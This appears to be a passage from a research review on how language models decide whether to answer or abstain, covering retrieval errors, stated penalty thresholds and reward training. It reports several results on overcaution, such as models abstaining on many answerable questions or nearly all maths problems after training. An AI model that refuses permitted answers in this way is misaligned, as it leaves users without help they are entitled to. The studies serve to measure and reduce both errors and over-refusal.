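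The models answered fewer misleading questions on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. HotpotQA questions need facts from several passages, and Setiawan suggests that changing a name may break the link between those passages and that the models then detect the break. Natural errors may be harder or easier to detect than these artificial ones. Larger models also store more facts, which should help them detect a false passage if they don't simply follow it.

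### Contradictory and partial documents

When documents contradict each other, a model can notice an error that it could not have found from one document alone. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a test of 114 questions about invented companies and people, in Japanese and in English translation. Claude Sonnet 4 spotted the contradiction every time, while many other models relied on a single source. But there were only three contradictory cases per language, too few to rank the models.

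Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining when it should have, doing so in 95% of such cases in Japanese and 97% in English. Most of these cases simply lacked evidence. It also abstained on 25.9% of the questions it could have answered, the highest rate of the 15 models. GPT-5 abstained correctly in 90% of cases in Japanese and 93% in English, and unnecessarily on 6.5% of answerable questions. GPT-5 would be the better choice for an assistant that helps with office paperwork. Claude's extra abstentions might be justified when L is high, because in English most of its failures on answerable questions were abstentions, not wrong answers.

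Some unnecessary abstentions came from how the system prepared the documents. When it split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to find the relevant figures and often abstained. Keeping dosing tables whole is a remedy with fewer drawbacks than lowering the cut-off.

Documents can also cover only part of a question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote 30 cases with three-part questions, such as whether a student's overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the student needs and whether a 70% average is enough. Without an instruction to keep to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part reduced the rates to 0% and 6%.

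This small pilot used short, tidy material, so the instruction may work less well on a long list of search results. The remaining errors were also harder to spot. The models turned "most programmes require 6.5" into an unqualified statement that the student needed 6.5. A medicines assistant could make the same mistake with a leaflet that allows "most adults" 4 g a day, and give the wrong advice to someone who weighs 45 kg. A sufficiency check would miss this because the leaflet contains the answer.

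Even measuring such overstatement is difficult. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the responses given under the added instruction and found extra or strengthened claims in 2% of its own covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked the same responses and found them in 17% of Haiku's and 19% of Llama's. Mohammadi checked a sample of 30 parts by hand and agreed with Haiku on only 20 and with Sonnet on only 22.

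### Searching too much

When Xie and colleagues gave models access to search in their January 2026 study, most of the drop in correct abstentions came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by an average of about 2.5 percentage points.

The content of the retrieved documents affected abstention more than whether the model searched. When all the retrieved documents seemed to support some answer to an unanswerable question, six models correctly abstained only 16–20% of the time. When all the documents indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained 89–99% of the time. Such documents made up only 13–22% of what the searches returned for unanswerable questions, and leaflets also seldom list the questions they leave open.

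Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind to the library for each question, but correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 percentage points. Showing the models a few examples of appropriate abstention worked better, raising correct abstentions from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

Newer models don't always abstain less when they have documents. *DeclineCraft* (2026), from October, compares models without retrieval, with one search and with repeated searches:

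| Model | Measure | No search | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Correct abstentions | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Accuracy | 54.1% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Correct abstentions | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Accuracy | 37.7% | 73.9% | 76.9% |

The first search improved both accuracy and abstention for these two models. Repeated searching then barely helped Gemini 3 Flash, and it raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3 points but lowered its correct abstention by 17.6 points. The different questions may explain why the first search hurt in one study and helped in the other. Many of Xie and colleagues' questions have no answer anywhere, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, but a search for that will always return plenty of pages about the World Cup.

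Google now sells a system that uses the sufficiency check to direct further searches. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, give the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions. If the first search finds nothing on allergies, the check flags the missing information and the system searches again for "rashes" or "adverse events".

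The system got 90.1% of 824 questions right when it had to choose among four document collections. That is good accuracy, but the figure doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions in the other 9.9%. The check also cannot prove that a patient has no allergies when the records don't mention any.

### Testing whether the answer follows from the documents

When a document lacks the answer, a model can recall something from training and present it as if it came from the document. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) exposes this by replacing the names in the question and the documents with invented ones. The system asks the changed question, translates any invented names in the answer back, and compares the result with the original answer. It does this three times and abstains unless at least two of the results match.

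Suppose a leaflet gives no dose and the assistant answers "4 g" from memory. If the system changes "paracetamol" to "zelomine" throughout, the assistant has no memory of the drug to draw on and will probably stop giving that answer. If the leaflet does give the dose, the answer should stay the same. (The published system replaces mainly people, organisations, places and dates, so it would need adapting for drug names.)

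Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.1 and other models. On a dataset where none of the questions could be answered from their documents, GPT-5.1 abstained on 5.1% of questions with a plain prompt and 38.7% with a prompt that encouraged abstention. The rate rose to 70.1% with *Twin Worlds* and 70.7% with the sufficiency check. But on a set of answerable questions, GPT-5.1 abstained on 49.6% with the sufficiency check and only 0.5% with *Twin Worlds*.

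The researchers also assembled 200 unanswerable cases in which repeated answers agreed and the documents seemed sufficient. *Twin Worlds* abstained on 71% of them, compared with 9% for the agreement check and 11% for the sufficiency check. Those two low figures are unsurprising, because they chose cases where both checks favoured answering. A fairer comparison is with the best other method not used to select the cases, which abstained on 31%.

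The test shows only that an answer follows from the documents. If a leaflet misprints the dose as 6,000 mg, the assistant will give 6,000 mg for both paracetamol and "zelomine", and the system will release the answer.

### Answering from memory

*Twin Worlds* also withholds right answers that come from memory. Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should give such answers, and this affects how they score their experiments. Joren and colleagues count a right answer as right wherever it came from. Setiawan counts any answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even a correct one, and Mohammadi counts an unsupported claim as a failure even if it is true. Some of the failures in these studies would therefore have done users no harm.

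Under Chow's rule, whether an assistant should answer depends only on its probability of being right. If it is 99% likely to be right about the maximum dose of paracetamol, withholding the answer because the leaflet omits it leaves the user worse off.

Chen and colleagues object to rewarding models for correct answers during training, because a model earns the same reward whether it recalled the answer or found it in the documents. It then learns to recognize which questions it can answer rather than to judge whether the evidence is adequate. The model's memory may also be out of date, and it contains nothing about private records. These are good reasons to distinguish remembered answers from documented ones, but they don't show that an assistant should never give a remembered answer.

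It is also hard to tell whether a right answer came from memory or luck. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B got 19.8% of the unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft* right, although those questions appear to depend on pages newer than its published training cut-off. A few right answers are therefore weak evidence that a model's memory is reliable on a subject.

Whether the assistant may answer from memory depends partly on the question. If a nurse asks for the limit in a hospital's own protocol, and the hospital has set it at 3 g for frail patients, "4 g" is wrong even though it matches the national maximum. The assistant should abstain if it cannot find the protocol. If a member of the public asks for the usual maximum, the source matters only because it affects how accurate the answer is and how easily the user can check it.

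Users can catch some errors when the assistant shows them the leaflet, which can justify a higher threshold for answers from memory. Suppose L is 9 when the assistant shows the leaflet and 19 when it has nothing to show. With c = 0, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The operator should also set a separate cut-off for answers from memory, using labelled questions that the library does not cover, and have the assistant tell the user that the answer is not in its documents.

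A threshold of 0.95 may let through few answers from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newer models in these experiments, got only 54.1% of the answerable questions in *DeclineCraft* right without documents. Common facts such as the paracetamol limit could still pass, but allowing models to answer from memory in general would produce far too many errors.

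## Experiments that state the cost of error in the prompt

An operator can also write the cost of an error into the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. This needs no labelled sample and works with any chatbot, so it would be the easiest way to set a threshold if models followed the prompt. In 2026, several groups tested whether they do.

### Tests that announce their scoring

To fix tests that reward guessing, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on that test, WildBench, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6. They doubt that extra tests for invented facts will help as long as the main tests reward guessing, so they want to change the main tests.

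In what they call an open rubric, each question comes with a statement of how errors and abstentions score. In their wording, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. A model with probability p of being right expects p from answering and t from abstaining, so it should answer when p is above t. This is equivalent to the error penalty of t/(1 − t) that follows from Chow's rule. To see why, subtract t from every score and then divide by 1 − t:

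| Outcome | Original score | After subtracting t | After dividing by 1 − t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 − t | 1 |
| Abstained | t | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −t | −t/(1 − t) |

Neither step changes which choice is best, because each applies equally to all three outcomes. Kalai and colleagues chose to give credit for abstaining because they think credit is easier to understand than a penalty, and a small comparison suggested that the two wordings work about equally well.

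### Four frontier models

In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to four frontier models of late 2025, with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. These are their scores on the penalty scale, where a system that never answers scores 0:

| Model | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
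| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. SimpleQA is hard, but any of the models could have scored 0 by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues also wanted to know whether stating the scoring in the prompt would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce errors. They tried a simple consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system releases the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

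When the prompt had no scoring rule, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who goes by accuracy would reject the check, although it appears from the published scores to have cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. It raised the other three models' scores at every penalty, including 0.

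The result for a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the method for that case. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. Stating the rule makes such a switch possible, but the consistency check alone would still have lowered accuracy.

Stating the rule also had some effect without the check. With a 1-point penalty for errors, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. The prompt can also change which model scores higher. In a new run of the SimpleQA comparison between two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the prompt told both never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, knew at least as much as o4-mini but had scored lower because it abstained more.

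### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A negative score doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have overestimated its chance of being right, or it may have paid little attention to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a study by Dongsun Moon from November 2026, tries to tell these apart. It lists three requirements for following a stated threshold profitably:

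- Abstaining has to be an available reply.
- The model has to compare the threshold with a probability of being right.
- It needs a usable estimate of that probability, and has to use it.

A model can meet the first requirement and abstain a great deal without meeting the other two.

Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from four model families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training. The questions were from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, with or without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

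| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Under the rule, a higher threshold should raise abstention.

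Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the line, four of them abstained on only 38–66% of the questions, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the number in it. With a threshold of 0.75 and without the extra line, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that set no threshold and only allowed the models to say they didn't know led to a rate of 55%.

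Decisions on single questions were also inconsistent. If a model's confidence in an answer stays fixed, it can't sensibly withhold the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and give it at 0.9. Without the extra line, the models made this kind of reversal on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released version of OLMo 3 did so on 40.1%. Some of these reversals may not show faulty reasoning, because the stated threshold could change the model's confidence, and the decisions are noisy.

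The flat abstention rates could also be reasonable if a model had less than 50% confidence in nearly all its answers, since it should then abstain at every threshold Moon tried. With the extra line, OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions, and when it had to answer those, it got only 32% right. But when asked for a percentage, it put its confidence at 90% or more for 93% of its answers. If those percentages reflected its actual confidence, it should have answered far more often.

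### Supplying the probability

Moon also gave the model the probability that its answer was correct, so that it did not have to estimate this itself. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own answer, this probability and a threshold, and asked whether to release the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should release the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. If it is 95%, the model should release the answer at both thresholds, and if it is 20%, it should abstain at both.

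Moon measured how much a higher threshold reduced the chance of releasing the answer in cases where the threshold should change the decision, then subtracted the reduction in cases where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0, and the average was 0.037. A hesitant model can score well below 1 even if its decisions change around the right points, but one such pattern would still have scored 0.22, well above that average.

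The released OLMo 3 was as likely to answer as to abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 0.5, 64% when it was 0.75, and 68% when it was 0.9. This switching point rose with the threshold, as it should, but not by enough. For the released Tulu 3, the estimated switching point fell from 11% to 5% as the threshold rose.

Some of the models may not have accepted the probability stated in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to that probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only a hypothetical quiz, the three Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. They could apply the rule to some extent in that setting, but hardly at all when the prompt included their own answer.

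A model that passes this test won't necessarily behave correctly on real questions either. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the version with answers, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is a cut-off outside the model, which then always answers. Moon recalibrated each model's P(True) on labelled questions and released the answer if the result was above t. The 12 small models gave these results on average:

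| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Right | Answered with the outside cut-off | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside cut-off responds to the threshold because the program enforces it. At a threshold of 0.5, it scored 0.134 higher on the penalty scale than the "I abstain" line. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 0.9 neither method did much better than never answering. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, those selected using P(True) were not clearly better than those the models had selected themselves. The gain at 0.5 seems to come from answering far more questions when the threshold permits it.

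Those results depend on labels from the same kind of questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than both the "I abstain" line and never answering. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the cut-off was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. This is probably because PopQA's facts are more obscure, so the same P(True) means a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA.

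The number of labels needed depends on the model and the threshold. For the released OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, a correction based on 100 labelled questions left the system slightly worse than one that never answers, while a correction based on 200 left it slightly better.

An outside cut-off helped larger models too. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, penalties of up to 100 points for errors. The prompt stated the penalty but not the confidence needed to justify answering, so the models had to work out that a penalty of 100 calls for 99% confidence. Their abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

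The models' stated confidence also stayed about the same at every penalty, as it should, since the chance of being right doesn't depend on the stakes. The failure was in deciding whether to answer or abstain, so Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence afterwards.

Applying an outside cut-off to the models' stated confidence raised GPT-5-mini's average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. These averages cover penalties (L) of 10 or more, and each score is divided by 1 + L so that large penalties don't dominate. All ten models improved but still did worse than a system that never answers. They were badly overconfident, and for Gemini 3 Flash the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 50 percentage points. An outside cut-off needs corrected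 probabilities, but here it was applied to the raw stated confidence.

### Rewards, penalties and permission to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve the prompt by asking for a confidence score, stating the payoffs and adding five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether abstaining had avoided an error or withheld a right answer.

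In the main version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and an abstention earned 0.4. A reward for abstaining is a negative cost c, so the threshold is (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1) = 0.70. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. Correct use of the threshold would have kept that share to 30% at most. Without either the payoffs or the principles, the model answered more questions and got a higher share of them wrong. Without the confidence score, it answered only 25% of the questions, and many of the extra abstentions were on questions it would have got right.

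The researchers then made the payoffs extreme, which is a good test of whether a model takes the numbers into account. The threshold column follows from the payoffs:

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Correct threshold | Share of answers wrong | Right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 90.6% |
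| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had almost no effect. A very large reward for abstaining made GPT-5 mini more cautious, but it still gave two thirds of its right answers when the reward for abstaining was 40 times the reward for a right answer.

This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that a larger credit for abstaining changes little. Moon suggests that the two results are compatible if the presence of a reward for abstaining matters much more than its size. The way a prompt permits abstention matters in both studies. GPT-5 mini and Llama 3 8B answered nearly everything by default, but when Zong and colleagues simply told them to say "I don't know" if uncertain, coverage fell to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

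The most encouraging results come from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first measured the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model without offering a way to abstain, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. Low confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as question type.

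One study tested whether confidence causally affects the decision to abstain by changing Gemma's internal activations. The researchers recorded the activations when Gemma's confidence was high and when it was low, then added the difference to its activations on new questions. Gemma abstained less when they boosted its confidence this way and more when they suppressed it. So models can base the decision on their internal confidence, even though the other studies found that they handle stated stakes poorly.

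In a last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it accurately. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. If one of four options is right, the best choice has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model with sensible probabilities would never abstain at that threshold.

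These models may have responded to the threshold at all because the prompt spelled out the steps, whereas the models tested by Wang and colleagues had to derive the threshold from the penalty. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the wording may not explain the difference.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 to follow a threshold. The training used 2,276 trivia questions, each with several prompts: no rule, an instruction never to abstain, a threshold of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model learned to answer if its corrected P(True) was higher and otherwise to say "I don't know". The test then included thresholds that were not in the training:

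| Stated threshold | In training? | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | No | 17% |
| 0.50 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.60 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0% |

The model should have answered most often at 0.30, but it answered less often there than at 0.50. At 0.75 it abstained so often that it did no better than a system that never answers.

A request for brevity also removed nearly all of the trained abstention. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at 0.75 rose from 1% to about 93%. Operators often put a line like that in their instructions.

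Training on four thresholds instead of two helped. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions on individual questions were almost always consistent. At 0.75 it still scored no better than never answering, while the untrained OLMo 3 with an outside cut-off scored slightly above zero. The line about short replies still undid the abstention.

These failures may be specific to OLMo 3. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, though that was a single run on 500 questions. Moon's method trained the model to copy fixed responses, and training that rewards good decisions might generalise differently.

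### From small models to frontier models

On a SimpleQA-style test, the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, but none of the four released small models did. Moon's results therefore don't show that frontier models ignore thresholds. Larger open models also seem to respond more to thresholds than smaller ones. When the prompt supplied the probability, the responsiveness score rose from 0.15 for Qwen3-8B to 0.46 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.01 for the released OLMo 2 7B to 0.25 for the 32B version. OLMo 2 32B also scored well above zero at a threshold of 0.75 without the "I abstain" line.

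The small models show that a prompt can greatly increase abstention without making the model sensitive to the stakes, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence of that sensitivity in a model of any size. To find out whether a frontier model follows a threshold, a tester has to change only the number in the prompt and check which questions the model stops answering. It also helps to give the model the probability that its answer is correct, because a model with a negative score may be applying the threshold correctly to an inflated estimate of that probability.

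The studies agree on the main point, that models from 3 billion parameters up to the frontier models of late 2025 depart from a stated threshold. They disagree about whether the number has any effect. It clearly had an effect on the largest models, little or none on Moon's, and almost none on those Wang and colleagues tested, some of which were recent commercial models. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. None gave the models retrieved documents either, so even a model that follows a threshold in these tests could fail to do so when its prompt contains a misprinted leaflet.

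### When the user states no threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real users rarely state a threshold. Tests that keep the scoring hidden are closer to ordinary use. They could also measure whether a model, without being told, treats a question about a dose more cautiously than one about a film. Open rubrics don't measure this, and a model that follows a stated threshold perfectly might still be unable to choose a suitable one when none is stated.

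One argument for stating the penalty in the prompt is that a hidden rule only works if it matches how harmful errors are, and people disagree about that. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers. If a test's hidden penalties are too low or too high, an overconfident or overcautious model will outscore one that judges the risk well. Stating the rule removes the ambiguity, so a model can adjust how readily it answers, much as students guess more in an exam when they know that wrong answers lose no marks.

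This is a good argument about how to score tests, but most people who ask an assistant about a dose won't state a threshold. The operator can state one for them in the instructions that precede every conversation. A model that did well on open rubrics at many thresholds would be easier to control this way. The operator would still have to test the exact instructions in use, since one added sentence about short replies undid the abstention that Moon had trained.

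## Experiments that train models to abstain

A developer can also build the threshold into the model by training it with rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and an abstention 0. These are the average scores for answering:

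| Chance of being right | Penalty L = 1 | Penalty L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| 50% | 0 | −4.0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 9, the chance must be above 90%. Chow's rule with c = 0 gives the same thresholds.

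Nobody has to know in advance how likely the model is to answer correctly, because its replies provide an estimate. Suppose a model replies to one question eight times, with four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the average score is 0.25, so the abstentions, which score 0, are below average and training makes them rarer. With a penalty of 9, the average is −1.75, so training makes them more common. The average is positive exactly when the share of given answers that are right (here 67%) is above the threshold set by the penalty.

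If all eight of a model's replies to a question during training are answers, the training can't make abstaining more likely, however large the penalty for wrong answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with Granite 3.3 2B, a small model that almost never abstained on maths problems before training. They penalised wrong answers four times as heavily as abstentions, but after training the model abstained on none of the problems.

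### Fine-tuning on questions the model got wrong

One remedy is to show the model examples of abstaining first. In a method called R-Tuning, the developer tests the model on the training questions, replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" where the model fails, and trains the model on the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers per question and made the replacement only if all were wrong. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time would keep its reference answer 92% of the time, so these labels don't teach the model a useful threshold for abstaining.

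One version of R-Tuning helped on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 33.1% of the questions, and the model gave almost as many right answers as before. But on school maths problems, which were not part of the training, R-Tuning made the model abstain 91.3% of the time and reduced its right answers from 83.0% to 2.4%.

Jha and colleagues compared R-Tuning's labels with "I don't know" labels on a random 30% of the questions, applying reinforcement learning after each. On maths, the random labels led to 35% right and 26% wrong answers, while the R-Tuning labels led to 21% right and 34% wrong. They attribute the difference to the number of "I don't know" labels, since R-Tuning had put them on about 60% of the questions. The random labels were no better on medical questions, and the test sets had only about 100 questions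 each.

### Three-way rewards

TruthRL is a training method that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Wei and colleagues compared it with training that treats abstentions as errors. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, again with retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
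| Copying the reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave half as many wrong answers as the model trained only to be right, but also 3.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions. It did less well on MuSiQue, a harder dataset that was not used in training. It abstained on 69% of those questions but still got slightly more than half of its answers wrong, although its rewards favored answering only when it had a more than 50% chance of being right.

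Changing the reward for abstaining should move the threshold. With 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention, the threshold is (1 + r)/2. Jha and colleagues tried four values of r on multiple-choice medical questions:

| Reward r | Threshold | Granite 2B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen3 4B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
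| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

Qwen became more cautious in steps. Granite went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing, which was slightly too cautious for the rewards in the last row. Under those rewards, always abstaining earns 30 points per hundred questions, while the version of Granite in the row above would earn about 32.

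In Wei and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL's abstentions on CRAG also rose gradually, from 15.4% to 33.7%, as r went from −0.5 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL in October 2026 on factual questions without documents and found that r affected abstention much less. Over the same range of r, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In another series, raising r from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop suddenly, though at −0.9 a model should abstain only when it is less than 5% sure. The rewards don't reliably determine the threshold a model ends up with, so a developer has to measure it.

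### Why rewarding right answers doesn't teach a model to judge documents

Training that rewards only right answers gives a model no incentive to abstain when evidence is missing. Suppose a medicine's leaflet omits the maximum dose, and the model's guess from memory is right 10% of the time. Guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining, just as answering does when the leaflet states the dose. In the CRAG experiment, this kind of training improved the answers, but the model abstained on only 0.2% of the questions.

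With a three-way reward, the same guess has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model gains by noticing that the dose is missing. But the reward still depends only on whether the answer is right. If nearly all the leaflets in training are accurate, the model is usually rewarded for trusting them and gets little practice with misprints. If the developer takes the reference answers from those same leaflets, a model that repeats a misprint gets the full reward. A correct answer that the model guessed or remembered also gets the same reward as one it took from the leaflet, as Chen and colleagues objected.

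The comparison on CRAG shows that three-way rewards reduce errors when a model has documents, but it does not show that the model can recognise a misleading document. A developer would probably have to include altered documents in training to teach that.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence and for a single penalty

A developer can instead train the model to state an accurate confidence, then choose the threshold for abstaining. A method called RLCR rewards right answers and adds a Brier-style score, which is based on the squared error of the stated confidence. The expected error is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

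In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) compared RLCR with a simpler approach, training a separate model for each error penalty. Both approaches used Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition maths. The RLCR model was counted as abstaining when its stated confidence fell below the threshold for the given penalty.

| Penalty L | Threshold | RLCR with cut-off: right | Wrong | Trained for that penalty: right | Wrong |
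|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% |

At a penalty of 10, the model trained for it gave 20 more right answers per hundred problems with almost the same number of errors. This is the best evidence for a trained threshold, but some of the gap arose because the cut-off used in the comparison was badly placed. Raising that cut-off from 83% to 91% withheld 38.2 right answers and 3.2 wrong ones per hundred problems. Because 92% of the withheld answers were right, releasing them would have raised the score even at a penalty of 10. Keeping the lower cut-off would have closed about a third of the difference in score, and an operator could have discovered this using a labelled sample.

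The trained model would probably still have done better. It answered 66% of the problems and got 4.2% of those answers wrong. The RLCR model had a higher error rate both when it answered 45% of the problems and when it answered 87%.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model for all the penalties by stating the penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models. A model that ignores the stated penalty can get the same reward as one trained on the average penalty, so it can do fairly well without learning to adjust to each penalty. Moon's training on stated thresholds also failed to carry over reliably to new thresholds.

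Training for a single penalty also worked on medical exam questions, though with a weak model. Qwen3-1.7B got 50% of them right when errors cost nothing. These are the results after training with penalties:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Questions answered | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 7.3% | 87.0% |

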